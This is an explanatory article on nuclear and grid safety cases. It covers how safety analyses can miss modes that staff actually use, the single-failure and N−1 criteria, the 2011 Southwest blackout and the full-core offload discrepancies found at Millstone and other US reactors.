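# Gaps between analysed and practised operating modes in safety cases

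## What a safety case covers and what it assumes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants and railways, and armed forces have them for aircraft. The argument holds only for the analysed conditions. If people routinely run the system in some other way, every calculation in the case can be correct without establishing whether the system is safe as they run it.

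An operating mode is a way of running a system, defined by its configuration, its load, the people and controls in place, and the task. A power station at full output is in a different mode from the same station with a pump dismantled for repair. An analysed mode is one in which the safety analysis has shown that the system stays within its limits. A practised mode is one in which people routinely run the system. Ideally, every practised mode has been analysed, and a gap exists when one has not.

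### Claims, evidence and context

Safety engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a diagram. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the terms for one such notation. A goal is a claim, such as "System X can tolerate single component failures". A strategy explains how smaller claims add up to a larger one. A solution refers to evidence, such as a fault tree, which maps the combinations of failures that lead to a hazard. Context sets the scope within which a claim holds, and an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

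Context and assumptions matter most here, because SCSC lets authors limit a claim to a specified context. An assumption attached to a high-level claim applies to the whole argument beneath it, so authors need not repeat it further down. This keeps the diagrams readable, but an engineer who opens the case at one calculation may find no trace of the assumption it rests on. One of the standard's sample assumptions is that the analysts have identified all credible hazards. A team can have good reason to believe this about the plant they studied, but it can stop being true once staff adopt a way of working that the team never saw.

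*Safety cases*, a June 2026 guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. The guide's sample claim is that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier "in normal operation and anticipated faults", so the claim includes the conditions under which it holds. ONR expects a safety case to state any limits on its validity and to cover all intended operating modes, including shutdown and maintenance. Because of the word "intended", this requirement may not cover modes that staff use but no designer intended. ONR partly addresses this by also expecting the case to accurately reflect how people currently operate the facility.

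Safety case authors who work far from the plant find this hard. ONR illustrates the problem with findings from Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people. Operators at the aircraft's base did not know that the original Nimrod safety case existed, and anyone who wanted full access to it had to use a single computer terminal at the contractor's site. *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (ONR, 2026) describes the merger of two older guides into the new one as part of an effort to return safety cases to their original purpose as practical, operational documents.

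A nuclear plant's safety case also has a legal side, the licensing basis, which is the set of documents and commitments that the regulator's permission to operate is based on. In the US, *§ 54.3 Definitions* in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) defines a plant's current licensing basis as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requirements that apply to the plant, the owner's written commitments on how to meet them, and the plant's design basis, so long as these are on the official docket and in effect. Two similar plants can therefore have different licensing bases. For instance, NRC staff noted that they had issued no specific guidance on cooling systems for spent fuel pools until 1975, after most of the operating reactors had received their construction permits. Anyone who wants to know which conditions the analysis covered at a given reactor has to read that reactor's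 own file.

### How engineers write down an operating envelope

The operating envelope is the set of conditions and limits within which the safety analysis claims to hold. Some of it comes from studying failures. Under the NRC's *Standard Review Plan*, the manual for staff who review reactor applications, analyses of how the plant responds to postulated equipment failures help to determine the limiting conditions for operation. British licensees call their limits operating rules, and ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)* lists the forms they take:

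- Limits on measured quantities, such as temperature, power or acidity.
- Requirements on configuration and people: which equipment must be available, how staff may connect it, and how many staff must be present in each mode.
- Settings at which protective systems start to act.
- Times, such as how often to check a device, how long it may stay out of service and how quickly an operator must respond.
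- Physical thresholds, such as the point at which fuel cladding melts.
- Underlying assumptions, such as how often staff perform a task or how long it takes.

A single rule can combine several of these. ONR describes a reactor that normally needs all four of its emergency feed pumps. The rules might let staff take one out of service for planned maintenance for perhaps 24 hours, with a limit on power or extra checks elsewhere. They might also allow a second absence for a shorter period before the reactor has to shut down. The analysis then covers running on three pumps, but only for a day. It may also depend on how many such days there are in a year, which a limit on the length of each absence does not control. The guide therefore includes task frequency among the assumptions worth writing down.

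An invented example shows how much one claim depends on. A tank holds 1,000 cubic metres of water that cools hot material, and the material gives off less heat with each day since its use. Two pumps each push tank water through a separate cooler, with river water at 20°C on the other side. Each cooler removes 0.15 megawatts (MW) for every degree by which the tank is warmer than the river. With *n* pumps running and a heat load of *Q* megawatts, the tank settles at a temperature of

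*T* = 20 + *Q* / (0.15 × *n*) degrees Celsius.

The safety case claims that the water stays at or below 60°C even if one pump fails. It assumes a load of 5 MW, which the material reaches ten days after use.

| Heat load | Two pumps running | One pump running |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MW (ten days after use) | 37°C | 53°C |
| 8 MW (four days after use) | 47°C | 73°C |

At 5 MW the claim holds with some margin. Suppose staff then start loading the tank after four days to save time. On an ordinary day the gauge reads 47°C, well under the limit, and no alarm sounds. But the claim is now false, because losing one pump would heat the water to 73°C.

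That change in timing changed the load. Configuration also matters, because there is no cooling at all if pump A fails while pump B is dismantled. So does the river temperature. At 28°C in a hot summer, the tank would settle at 61°C on one pump even with the planned load. The initial state and staffing both matter when a power cut stops both pumps and an operator has to start a spare by hand, for which the safety case allows two hours. From the assumed starting point of 40°C, with 5 MW, the water takes about 4.7 hours to reach 60°C. From 47°C with 8 MW, it takes about 1.9 hours, so an operator who needs the full two hours is slightly too late. Both cases also depend on someone being on shift to start the spare.

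Whoever writes the case decides which of these assumptions become rules. If the only rule is the 60°C limit, staff who load material into the tank four days after use break no rule. If another rule bars loading material within ten days of use, a supervisor can check compliance against a calendar. ONR wants rules that can be checked in this way and that cover every permitted mode, including start-up, shutdown and temporary arrangements during maintenance and testing.

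### Normal, abnormal and emergency

Analysts also sort conditions by how often they expect them. A normal condition is part of planned operation. An abnormal condition is a departure from planned operation that may happen occasionally. An emergency is a rare condition that may never occur but that the plant must withstand. Formal schemes vary in the names and number of their classes. The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, a safety document for a Westinghouse reactor design, has four: normal operation, faults of moderate frequency, infrequent faults and limiting faults. eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), an optional US licensing framework, has "anticipated" event sequences, which are expected one or more times in a plant's life, followed by "unlikely" and "very unlikely" ones.

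Assigning one of these frequency labels to an event also determines which acceptance criteria the event must meet. The basic principle in the *AP1000 Design Control Document* is that the most probable occurrences should carry the least radiological risk, so a frequent event has to meet a stricter standard than a rare one. NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2023), a draft revision of the manual its reviewers use, also bases the choice of acceptance criteria on the frequency category. *Accident Analyses*, a chapter in one plant's safety documents, lists "unacceptable results" separately for expected transients, "abnormal (unexpected)" transients and postulated accidents.

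Suppose the tank's safety case had included the 8 MW load but classed it as an emergency that might happen once in forty years. The analysts might then test it with both pumps running, reasoning that a pump failure during such a rare event is too unlikely to count. The result would be 47°C, and the mode would pass. If they classed the load as normal, they would also have to assume the loss of one pump, a requirement engineers call the single-failure criterion. An equally correct calculation would then give 73°C, and the mode would fail.

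The lenient test is reasonable as long as the label is accurate. Suppose each spell at 8 MW carries a 1% chance of losing a pump, which would overheat the tank. The chance of overheating over forty years is then 1% with a single spell, but about 33% with one spell every year.

The same sorting applies to the pools where reactors keep their used fuel. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (1981) required reviewers to check that the pool had adequate cooling "during all operating conditions". Another edition has them consider the cooling that the fuel needs in normal, abnormal and accident conditions. Neither phrase makes clear which category a particular practice belongs in. For a new plant, someone has to decide this before there is any operating history to check the decision against.

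### Three forms of the gap

The simplest gap is a mode that nobody analysed. For example, staff might keep material in a tank for weeks with one pump dismantled, when the safety case covers only a tank with two working pumps. ONR lists incomplete scope among the typical symptoms of a poor safety case. A reader who knows to search the safety case for this mode will clearly see that it is missing.

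If a safety case misstates how often a mode is used, the error is harder to spot than a missing mode, because the file still contains the mode, a calculation and an acceptable answer. To find the error, the reader has to know how often staff use the mode in practice. At Millstone, a nuclear station in Connecticut, the safety analysis treated moving the whole reactor core into the fuel pool as an emergency measure, but workers did it routinely at refuelling.

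Practice can also change after a sound analysis. The mode keeps its name, but staff may run it with a heavier load, at an earlier time or with fewer people. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-14* (1997) describes an example. To shorten refuelling outages, utilities moved full cores into the spent fuel pool early in the outage, when the fuel gives off more heat. That left less time to recover if pool cooling failed, though the NRC still judged the risk from lost pool cooling to be low compared with the risk from events not involving the pools.

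The three forms can overlap. A step that staff once took rarely and now take every year begins as a change in practice and becomes a wrong label. The distinction is still useful because each form is detected differently. Comparing a list of the modes in use with the safety case reveals a missing analysis. Finding a wrong label requires counting how often staff use the mode, and finding changed practice requires comparing logged loads and times with those the analysts assumed.

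### Accidents beyond the design basis, and broken rules

The gap is different from an accident beyond the design basis, though the two are easy to confuse. The design basis, in the International Atomic Energy Agency definition that ONR uses, is the range of conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account. An accident goes beyond it when, for example, the safety measures that should control a fault also fail. Such an accident is unplanned, whereas staff plan and carry out a practised mode, often on a timetable. Under the eCFR definitions, the events that a plant's licence considers are unplanned, and each sequence of events starts from a set of initial plant conditions. The practised mode is part of those initial conditions. If the analysts have them wrong, even the mildest fault starts from a state that they did not consider.

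Breaking a rule that remains in force is different from operating outside the safety analysis. ONR gives the example of a glovebox, a sealed box in which workers handle radioactive material through fitted gloves. Analysis shows that it can hold four canisters of plutonium safely but cannot show this for five. The operating rule allows one canister, and further safety measures prevent more than two. A worker who puts in a second canister has broken the rule, and the operator has to record and investigate the breach. If staff instead kept to one canister but switched to a larger type that the analysts never considered, they would be obeying the rule but operating outside the analysis.

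In Britain, the licence condition on operating rules applies to every explicit or implicit limit in the safety case, whether or not it is labelled a rule, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). An operator who departs from an assumption buried in the safety case may therefore be in breach without knowing it. In practice, a formal operating rule should come with a routine check, while a departure from an assumption that nobody has turned into a rule may go unnoticed because no one is checking for it.

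## How the single-failure criterion depends on the operating mode

The single-failure criterion requires a system to keep performing its safety function after any one component fails. Regulators use it to make designers install spare equipment. But whether a pump is spare depends on how staff are running the system, so a design can meet the criterion in one mode but not in another. The cooling tank in the invented example met it at 5 MW and failed it at 8 MW.

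### The definition and the procedure

The US version of the criterion is in Appendix A of 10 CFR Part 50, which sets out general design criteria for nuclear plants. Appendix A defines a single failure as any event that leaves a component unable to perform its intended safety function. NRC's *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to NuScale Power LLC's Inadvertent Actuation* (2019), a staff paper for the agency's commissioners, traces how reviewers have used the definition. According to SECY-77-439, a 1977 staff paper it quotes, the criterion is meant to promote reliability "through the enforced provision of redundancy".

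An analyst applies the criterion in four steps:

1. Choose an event, such as a pipe break or a power cut, and the state of the plant when it happens. The state includes the heat load and any equipment already out of service.
2. Remove the one component whose failure would do the most harm.
3. Calculate the result with the equipment that remains.
4. Compare the result with the limit for that class of event.

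The operating mode enters at step 1, and an error there carries through to the result.

The failure in step 2 comes on top of the damage from the event itself, and it includes any further failures it causes. If one pump bursts and floods its neighbour, the analyst counts the loss of both as a single failure. *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion* (Basic and Vrbanic, 2015), a study for Canada's nuclear regulator, adds that the system usually has to cope with any faults that tests cannot detect. The worst component to lose may also be an inconspicuous one. If both of the tank's pumps draw electricity from the same switchboard, losing it stops all cooling, and the tank fails the test at any load.

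A dispute over NuScale's small reactor design shows how much step 2 can change a result. The reactor's emergency cooling system has five main valves, which should stay shut while the reactor is at high pressure. Each has a small blocking valve that closes quickly to stop the main valve from opening too early. In the most demanding event in NuScale's analysis, one main valve opens by mistake and the blocking valves on the other four work. NRC staff asked what would happen if one of those four blocking valves failed. Two main valves would then open at high pressure, and the reactor would lose coolant faster. The staff's calculations indicated that the fuel might exceed its thermal limits.

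### What analysts may leave out

Under SECY-77-439, analysts need to assume failure only in components with "a credible chance of failure", and three exclusions are common in practice.

In a fluid system, an active failure occurs when a part that has to move does not, or moves when it should not. A passive failure is a leak or a mechanical fault that obstructs the flow. For the first phase of emergency cooling, NRC reviewers assume only the worst active failure. For the long phase that follows, they assume either the worst active failure or one passive failure. In 2019, a footnote in Appendix A still described the conditions for considering passive failures in fluid systems as "under development". The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) written position is stricter. Basic and Vrbanic report that the IAEA expects designers to take passive failures into account unless they can show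 with high confidence that the failure is very unlikely and that the event would not affect the component.

Which failures count as passive is not always obvious. A check valve, which lets water flow one way only, has a moving part, but in 1977 the NRC's staff treated its failure to move as passive because they judged such failures very unlikely. In 1994 they changed the rule for new reactors that rely on weak natural forces, such as gravity, to move cooling water, because check valves had proved less reliable than expected and these designs depended on them more. The same kind of valve could therefore be exempt from the single-failure criterion in one plant but not in another.

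NuScale argued that its blocking valve resembled a check valve. The staff disagreed, because the valve was more complicated, had no operating history and might have to close in water that was flashing to steam. The commissioners settled the dispute in July 2019 by telling the staff to review the design without assuming that a blocking valve fails to close.

Permitted maintenance is also excluded from the single-failure criterion. When staff dismantle one of two pumps, the plant usually cannot survive the loss of the other. Regulators accept this for a limited time because they consider a failure unlikely in a short period. Under the IAEA guidance that Basic and Vrbanic review, operating rules should state how many systems must be running or on standby in each mode of normal operation. They should also state what staff must do if they cannot meet the requirement, such as reduce power or shut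 down, and how quickly. The permitted time should reflect the remaining redundancy, the reliability of the equipment and the added risk.

Analysts may also leave out the single failure when the event is rare. SECY-77-439 allows them to assume that some components work during other unlikely events. Analysts could therefore class the tank's 8 MW load as an emergency, and that classification also became important for spent fuel pools at US reactors. Likelihood is not otherwise part of the criterion, but this exclusion depends on an estimate of how often staff will use a mode.

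### Two trains in three modes

A train is a complete set of equipment that can do a job, such as a pump with its cooler and pipes. The tank has two trains. Suppose that each has a probability *q* = 0.01 of being unavailable when needed, and that a share *β* = 0.1 of that probability comes from causes that disable both trains together, such as a bad batch of bearings. The chance that a shared cause has disabled both is then *βq* = 0.001. The chance that a given train is unavailable from a cause that affects only that train is (1 − *β*)*q* = 0.009.

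At 5 MW, one train is enough, so the tank loses cooling only if both are unavailable:

*P* = (1 − *β*)²*q*² + *βq* = 0.000081 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0011.

The first term, 0.009 squared, is the chance that the two trains fail independently. The second is the chance that they fail from a shared cause.

If staff have dismantled one train for maintenance, the function depends on the other alone, so *P* = *q* = 0.01, about nine times as high as with both trains available. The value of *β* no longer matters, because any failure of the remaining train, whatever its cause, disables the function.

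At 8 MW, the tank needs both trains to stay below 60°C, so losing either one is enough to break the limit:

*P* ≈ 2(1 − *β*)*q* + *βq* = 0.018 + 0.001 = 0.019.

Either train can fail for a reason of its own, which gives the 0.018, and the shared cause adds 0.001. (The sum is slightly too high because it counts some overlapping failures twice.) The probability is more than 17 times the figure at 5 MW. It is also nearly twice the figure for a single train that can carry the load alone, because here both trains must work.

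| Mode | Trains available | Trains needed | Survives one failure? | Chance of losing the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW, both trains ready | 2 | 1 | Yes | 0.0011 |
| 5 MW, one train dismantled | 1 | 1 | No | 0.01 |
| 8 MW, both trains ready | 2 | 2 | No | 0.019 |

Redundancy is the number of trains available minus the number the operating mode requires. An equipment list alone cannot show this, because it would list two pumps in every case. By the same calculation, the tank needs three trains at 5 MW and four at 8 MW to survive one failure during maintenance.

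### Common-cause failure

In the 5 MW case, shared causes account for about 93% of the chance of losing cooling, although they cause only a tenth of each train's failures. Without shared causes, the probability would be 0.0001, about eleven times lower. A third identical train would hardly help. The chance of three independent failures is less than one in a million, but the probability of a shared cause disabling all three would still be about 0.001.

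Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause disables several components and defeats the redundancy. When a burst pump floods its neighbour, by contrast, one failure causes the other, so the analyst already counts both at step 2. If two pumps seize because the same technician used the wrong oil in each, neither failure caused the other, and removing one component at a time will not reveal the problem. The usual remedy is diversity, such as pumps from different makers, in separate rooms, on different power supplies. The same reasoning applies to layered safeguards on an AI model if one trick gets past every layer.

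The share *β* can also change with the mode. A crew that services both pumps in the same week is more likely to make the same mistake on both than a crew that services them six months apart.

NRC staff note in a paper on digital control systems that the introduction to Appendix A calls for applicants to consider concurrent, nonrandom failures of redundant elements in reactor protection systems. One of the appendix's criteria also calls for diversity as far as practical. However, a design can satisfy the single-failure criterion without meeting these separate requirements.

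### The N−1 rule for power grids

Grid operators call the same idea the N−1 criterion, and some ship designers use a similar test of the worst single failure. N stands for all the lines, transformers and generators in service. A grid is N−1 secure if it can lose any one of them without instability or cascading outages, in which one overload leads to the next. The criterion is part of the mandatory standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees in the US. FERC and NERC (2012), a joint report on a 2011 blackout, explains that a simulated loss has to match what would really happen. If one fault would make protective switches disconnect three pieces of equipment, the planner must remove all three from the simulation.

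Reactor designers mostly apply the criterion in advance, to a fixed list of events, but grid operators have to keep applying it because demand, weather and maintenance change the grid from hour to hour. After a line trips, the remaining grid becomes the new N and must be able to withstand another loss. Operators have to restore N−1 security as soon as possible, and within 30 minutes at most. They can do this by starting generators, reducing flows on heavily loaded lines or, as a last resort, disconnecting customers.

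NERC also had a rule for grids outside the analysed conditions. Its standard TOP-004-2, in force in 2011, treated any state for which nobody had determined valid operating limits as an emergency and gave operators 30 minutes to return to proven limits, even if no equipment had failed. According to Basic and Vrbanic, IAEA standards prohibit nuclear plant operators from intentionally exceeding their limits. If circumstances force operators to exceed them, the standards require formal instructions, based on safety analysis where applicable, that include how to return to normal operation. The weakness of both rules is that staff have to know they are outside the analysis.

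### The blackout of 8 September 2011

On 8 September 2011, a technician in Arizona skipped a step while isolating equipment on a 500-kilovolt line between the Hassayampa and North Gila substations, and the line tripped. Eleven minutes later, about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Baja California had no power. FERC and NERC concluded that the grid had not been in a secure N−1 state. The same line had tripped on 7 July without causing a cascade, so whether the grid could survive losing it depended on the state the grid was in.

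The temperature in El Centro, California, reached 46°C (115°F) that September afternoon. The normal summer peak had passed, which is when companies begin taking equipment out of service for maintenance. More than 600 MW of generation in Baja California was out, as were two 230-kilovolt lines near San Diego. With less local generation than at the summer peak, the region relied on heavy imports from Arizona.

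Two minutes before the line tripped, every major route into the area was below its limit. The Hassayampa line carried 78% of its rating, and Path 44, the corridor from the north into San Diego, carried 59%. An operator who compares each line with its own rating checks only the grid's present state, but the N−1 criterion concerns its state after a loss.

Two Imperial Irrigation District transformers at Coachella Valley show the difference. Each carried about 83% of its normal rating and would disconnect automatically at 127%. If one failed and all its load moved to the other, the other would carry 166%. Some of the power would in reality have taken other routes, but the district's software predicted, 44 minutes before the line tripped, that losing one transformer would still push the other past its trip point. The operator was not watching the display, and the software had no audible alarm.

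When the Hassayampa line tripped, power bound for San Diego shifted to the lower-voltage networks further north. Both Coachella Valley transformers disconnected within 40 seconds. More equipment disconnected after that, until Path 44 was carrying all the power into the San Diego area. When the current there passed 8,000 amps, it triggered an automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear station that disconnected Path 44. San Diego and the Baja California grid lost power in less than 30 seconds.

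FERC and NERC found that the official operating limits for the Hassayampa line and Path 44 were invalid that day, because planners had not studied how automatic protection schemes would behave in plausible failures. None of the companies involved, including Southern California Edison, which owned the San Onofre scheme, had studied what that scheme would do to the wider grid. Some planners had also left out equipment below 100 kilovolts, although the district's 92-kilovolt network ran in parallel with the major lines. By the logic of TOP-004-2, the operators were arguably in an emergency before the technician made his mistake. But their instruments showed flows within the limits, and they could not tell from those readings that the limits were wrong.

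The inquiry did not rule on whether anyone had broken the standards. Enforcement followed separately. FERC (2015) approved the sixth and last settlement, under which the Western Electricity Coordinating Council paid a $16 million penalty. The council was the coordinator with the highest authority over the western grid, and it issued no directives during the eleven minutes.

### Arguments for and against the criterion

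Much of the criterion's appeal is that it needs no failure data. Nobody knew how often NuScale's new blocking valve would fail, but NRC staff could still assume that one did and calculate what followed. Another reviewer can check the result by repeating the calculation. The search for the worst failure is also useful in itself. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005), a letter from the NRC's independent technical advisers, credits the search with making designers study weaknesses systematically and with generally producing robust designs.

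A fixed rule is also harder to argue away. NuScale's valve would have had to meet industry codes for design and testing, but NRC staff did not accept compliance as proof that the valve could not fail. They wrote that, by the same reasoning, plants would appear not to need redundant pumps, pipes and valves for emergency cooling either.

The committee's main criticism was that the criterion had not always produced adequate reliability. Redundancy alone may not protect against failures with a common cause, several independent failures, the loss of a support system such as electricity, or repeated human error. The NRC had already covered some of these cases with separate rules, including one on station blackout, the loss of a plant's alternating-current power.

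The criterion also does not account for likelihood. The tank at 5 MW passes whether the chance of losing cooling is 0.0001 or 0.0011. NRC staff modelled how redundancy in different systems affects the frequency of core damage, and the results varied by a factor of about a hundred. Removing redundancy from some systems greatly raised the frequency, while removing it from others made almost no difference. Requiring spares uniformly can therefore cost a lot where it achieves little. The committee added that the criterion sometimes directs attention to very rare events that may carry little risk.

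### Risk-informed alternatives

In 2005, NRC staff set out three alternatives in *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Alternatives to the Single-Failure Criterion* (2005), also known as SECY-05-0138. All three use probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts estimate how often different sequences of failures would occur and what would result:

- **Select failures by frequency.** Analysts would drop sufficiently unlikely sequences from the safety analysis and could add likely ones that the existing rules miss. The plant's owner would have to show that the combined frequency of everything excluded was small.
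- **Select systems by importance.** Plants would keep full redundancy in the systems that matter most for safety and could have less in the others.
- **Set reliability targets.** Owners would choose a target for each safety function and show that they meet it. Functions needed in frequent events would require more redundancy and diversity than those needed only in rare ones.

The staff also considered continuing to adjust the criterion case by case, and did not recommend any of the three. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed that it was too early to choose and wanted evidence that the benefits would justify the cost. In 2007, the commissioners deferred the wider rewrite that this work had become part of. NRC staff later described an industry method for reactors that are not cooled by ordinary water as an extension of the third approach. The method examines combinations of failures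 across a wide range of frequencies, so it does not need a separate single-failure rule.

Those methods handle common causes and likelihood better, but they depend even more on knowing how staff run the plant. If analysts treat a mode that occurs every year as a once-in-forty-years event, they will underestimate the frequency of every accident sequence that starts from it by a factor of forty. Under the first alternative, they might then drop those sequences altogether. The NRC showed some awareness of the problem in *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005), a proposed rule that would have relaxed some analyses of emergency cooling but also banned running a reactor at power in configurations that nobody had analysed.

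The issue has reopened since 2025. Executive Order 14300, signed that May, gave the NRC 18 months to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations. On 1 July 2026 the agency published a 553-page proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which its chairman, Ho Nieh, said would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, applicants could justify departures from the general design criteria in their licence applications, without requesting a separate exemption, and could propose risk-informed alternatives to fixed acceptance limits.

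The general design criteria contain the single-failure requirements for systems such as emergency cooling, so the change could make it easier to license a plant with less redundancy. The new routes would be voluntary, and existing reactors could keep their licensing bases. Nieh expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. CustomsMobile's copy of Appendix A, *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, checked for updates on 26 August 2026, still defined "Single Failure".

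## Full-core offloads at Millstone and other US reactors

The safety report for Millstone Unit 1 classed the plant's usual way of refuelling as an emergency, so nobody had to check whether the plant could refuel that way with a piece of cooling equipment out of action. The owner reported the mistake in 1993. The NRC later surveyed every operating US reactor and found 15, including Millstone 1, that needed to change either their practice or their licensing basis.

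### Refuelling, decay heat and the spent fuel pool

A power reactor runs on uranium fuel in metal tubes bundled into assemblies. Every year or two, the operator shuts the reactor down, replaces the most heavily used assemblies with fresh ones and rearranges the rest. Workers also use this shutdown, called an outage, for maintenance they cannot do while the reactor is running.

Operators can refuel a reactor in two ways. In a partial offload, they move perhaps a third of the core into storage and shuffle the rest inside the reactor vessel. In a full-core offload, they move every assembly into storage and later put back the ones that are still useful.

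Used fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor stops. Splitting uranium atoms leaves radioactive fragments, and these go on decaying whether or not the chain reaction is running. This decay heat falls quickly at first and then more slowly. A common approximation, for a reactor that has run for a time *T*, is

*P*(*t*) ∝ *t*<sup>−0.2</sup> − (*t* + *T*)<sup>−0.2</sup>,

where *t* is the time since shutdown. By this formula, a core that has run for two years gives off about seven times as much heat 150 hours after shutdown as it does a year after.

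Workers store the fuel under water in a spent fuel pool. *Operating Experience Feedback Report*, a 1997 NRC study by Ibarra, Jones and colleagues, describes a typical pool as about 40 feet (12 metres) deep, with concrete walls several feet thick and a stainless steel liner. About 23 feet (7 metres) of water covers the fuel, cooling it and shielding people from radiation. Pumps send the water through heat exchangers, which pass the heat to another cooling circuit and finally out of the plant. No system responds automatically if cooling stops, so operators must restore it.

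For most of the year, the pool holds only older fuel and needs little cooling. James Taylor, the NRC's executive director for operations, reported the staff's findings to the commissioners in *Resolution of Spent Fuel Storage Pool Action Plan Issues* (1996). Fuel in the pool, he wrote, gives off at least ten times as much heat during a full-core offload as it does while the reactor is running. Ibarra and colleagues add that one pump can generally cool the pool, except when workers have moved a full core into it soon after shutdown. A pool with two pumps may therefore have a spare for most of the year but not when the fuel is hottest. Many plants add capacity by connecting the system that normally cools the shut-down reactor.

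### The criteria for reviewing pools

A 1965 draft of the US regulators' criteria for spent fuel pools called for adequate cooling under "all anticipated normal and abnormal conditions, and credible accident conditions". One of the general design criteria of 1971 requires a heat removal system whose reliability reflects its importance to safety. A safety guide from the same period explained how to keep water in the pool, but Taylor notes that it had no specific guidance on cooling systems.

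The *Standard Review Plan* of 1975 filled that gap but was never binding. Only applicants who filed after 17 May 1982 had to compare their plants with it. Reviewers used its criteria as an aid to judgement and could accept a design that departed from them.

Many pools then had to hold more fuel than their designers had expected. Owners had planned to send used fuel away for storage or reprocessing. When this became unlikely, they installed racks that held the assemblies closer together, and nearly all of them needed licence amendments to do so. In 1978, the NRC sent guidance asking owners who requested these amendments to show, among other things, that cooling was adequate for the extra fuel. The NRC also re-examined a group of older reactors. Seven of these were still running in 1996, and at three of them the NRC had approved the extra storage on the basis of substantial changes to the cooling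 equipment.

As a result, one plant's safety report might give a detailed refuelling sequence with a temperature limit and a waiting time, while another's might give only a general description. Later practice could more easily conflict with a more specific report.

### The mismatch at Millstone Unit 1

Northeast Nuclear Energy, which ran Millstone 1, sent the NRC an event report on 18 October 1993. Its engineers had concluded a month earlier that the cooling system might have been unable to keep the pool below its design limit of 150°F (66°C) under certain conditions. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, attached the report to its 2012 letter *Fukushima Lessons Learned Tier 3 Items*.

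The plant's safety report defined a normal refuelling as one that moved a third of the core into the pool, and it called a full-core offload an emergency. The company explained that the *Standard Review Plan* required analysts to assume a single failure during a normal refuelling but not during an emergency offload. An analysis could therefore satisfy the plan by considering a full-core offload only with everything working.

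But in practice, the company wrote, Millstone 1 "typically performs a full core offload". That made a full offload with one failure the relevant test. The engineers ran it with these assumptions:

- Workers begin moving fuel 150 hours after shutdown, or a little over six days.
- They move 10 assemblies an hour.
- The water supplied to the pool's heat exchangers is at 85°F (29°C).
- The reactor's shutdown cooling system, which staff have connected by hand to help cool the pool, fails just as the last fuel arrives.
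- Nobody does anything to compensate.

At 10 assemblies an hour, an illustrative core of 600 assemblies would take 60 hours to move, so all the fuel would be in the pool by about the ninth day. The preliminary result was a pool temperature above 150°F, but the company gave no peak figure. The pool's own cooling system would still be running in this scenario, but it would be too small for the heat load, as a single pump would be for the invented tank at 8 MW.

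The company attributed the event to "inappropriate assumptions" in a 1988 analysis it had prepared to support denser storage racks. It reported no safety consequences. The last refuelling had been in April 1991, so by 1993 the fuel in the pool was giving off little heat. The company planned to revise its safety report to match actual refuelling practice and to add controls on scheduling or procedures before the next outage, due to start on 15 January 1994. Ibarra and colleagues, citing a 1996 revision of the event report, likewise report that during earlier outages the pool's cooling system could not have stayed within the limit by itself under certain postulated conditions.

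The event report does not give the date when full offloads became usual. If they were already usual in 1988, the label was wrong when the analysts used it. If they became usual later, the analysis was accurate at first but no longer matched practice.

### The licence amendment and the petition

In July 1995, Millstone's parent company, Northeast Utilities, asked the NRC to approve the full-core offload as a normal refuelling practice. According to the final report of the NRC's refuelling survey (NRC, 1996), the company also asked it to approve new methods of analysing heat removal and new technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence.

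In August, an engineer named George Galatis and a citizens' group called We the People petitioned against the amendment. NRC (1996), a staff paper on the petition, records their allegations that the company had knowingly operated Millstone 1 in violation of its licence for about 20 years and had obtained earlier amendments through false statements. Two NRC investigative offices were still looking into these claims that autumn.

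The NRC held a public meeting in Waterford, near the plant, on 8 November 1995, at short notice because of growing public interest. Staff discussed the safety of full offloads and their review of the application. Because of the investigations, they did not discuss the company's past operations. The next day, NRC (1995) announced that the company could move Millstone 1's full core into the pool during normal refuelling if it followed newly specified safeguards. The decision did not settle whether past operations had breached the plant's licence.

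By then, staff had noticed similar discrepancies at other plants. The staff sent the industry a notice on 1 December but saw no need for immediate action, because they were confident that pools had substantial, though variable, safety margins. On 28 December, they committed to checking refuelling practice at every operating reactor by May 1996.

### What the 1996 survey found

For each reactor, NRC staff first worked out what the licensing basis allowed. They read the safety report, the technical specifications, relevant licence amendments and correspondence on the official record, looking for four things:

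- Words that implied how often an offload would happen, such as "normal", "abnormal" or "emergency".
- The cooling equipment that the analysis assumed would be running, including whether it allowed for a single failure.
- Assumptions that affected the heat load, such as how long workers would wait before moving fuel.
- The pool's temperature limits and the reasons for them.

They then visited the plant or the company's offices and compared this with the operating procedures, administrative controls and engineering analyses. That was a sensible way to cover 110 reactors in a few months, but procedures show how a company intends to refuel. Logs of past outages would have been more direct evidence of what workers did.

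The survey's plant-by-plant list shows full-core offload as the routine method at 81 of the 110 reactors, so about three-quarters of the industry routinely did what Millstone's safety report had called an emergency. Most of the 81 had a licensing basis that permitted it. The staff found a potential conflict with the licensing basis at 15 of them, on nine sites: Cooper, McGuire 1 and 2, Millstone 1, North Anna 1 and 2, Oconee 1 to 3, South Texas 1 and 2, Summer, Turkey Point 3 and 4, and Vogtle 1. In some cases, the owner had already spotted the conflict.

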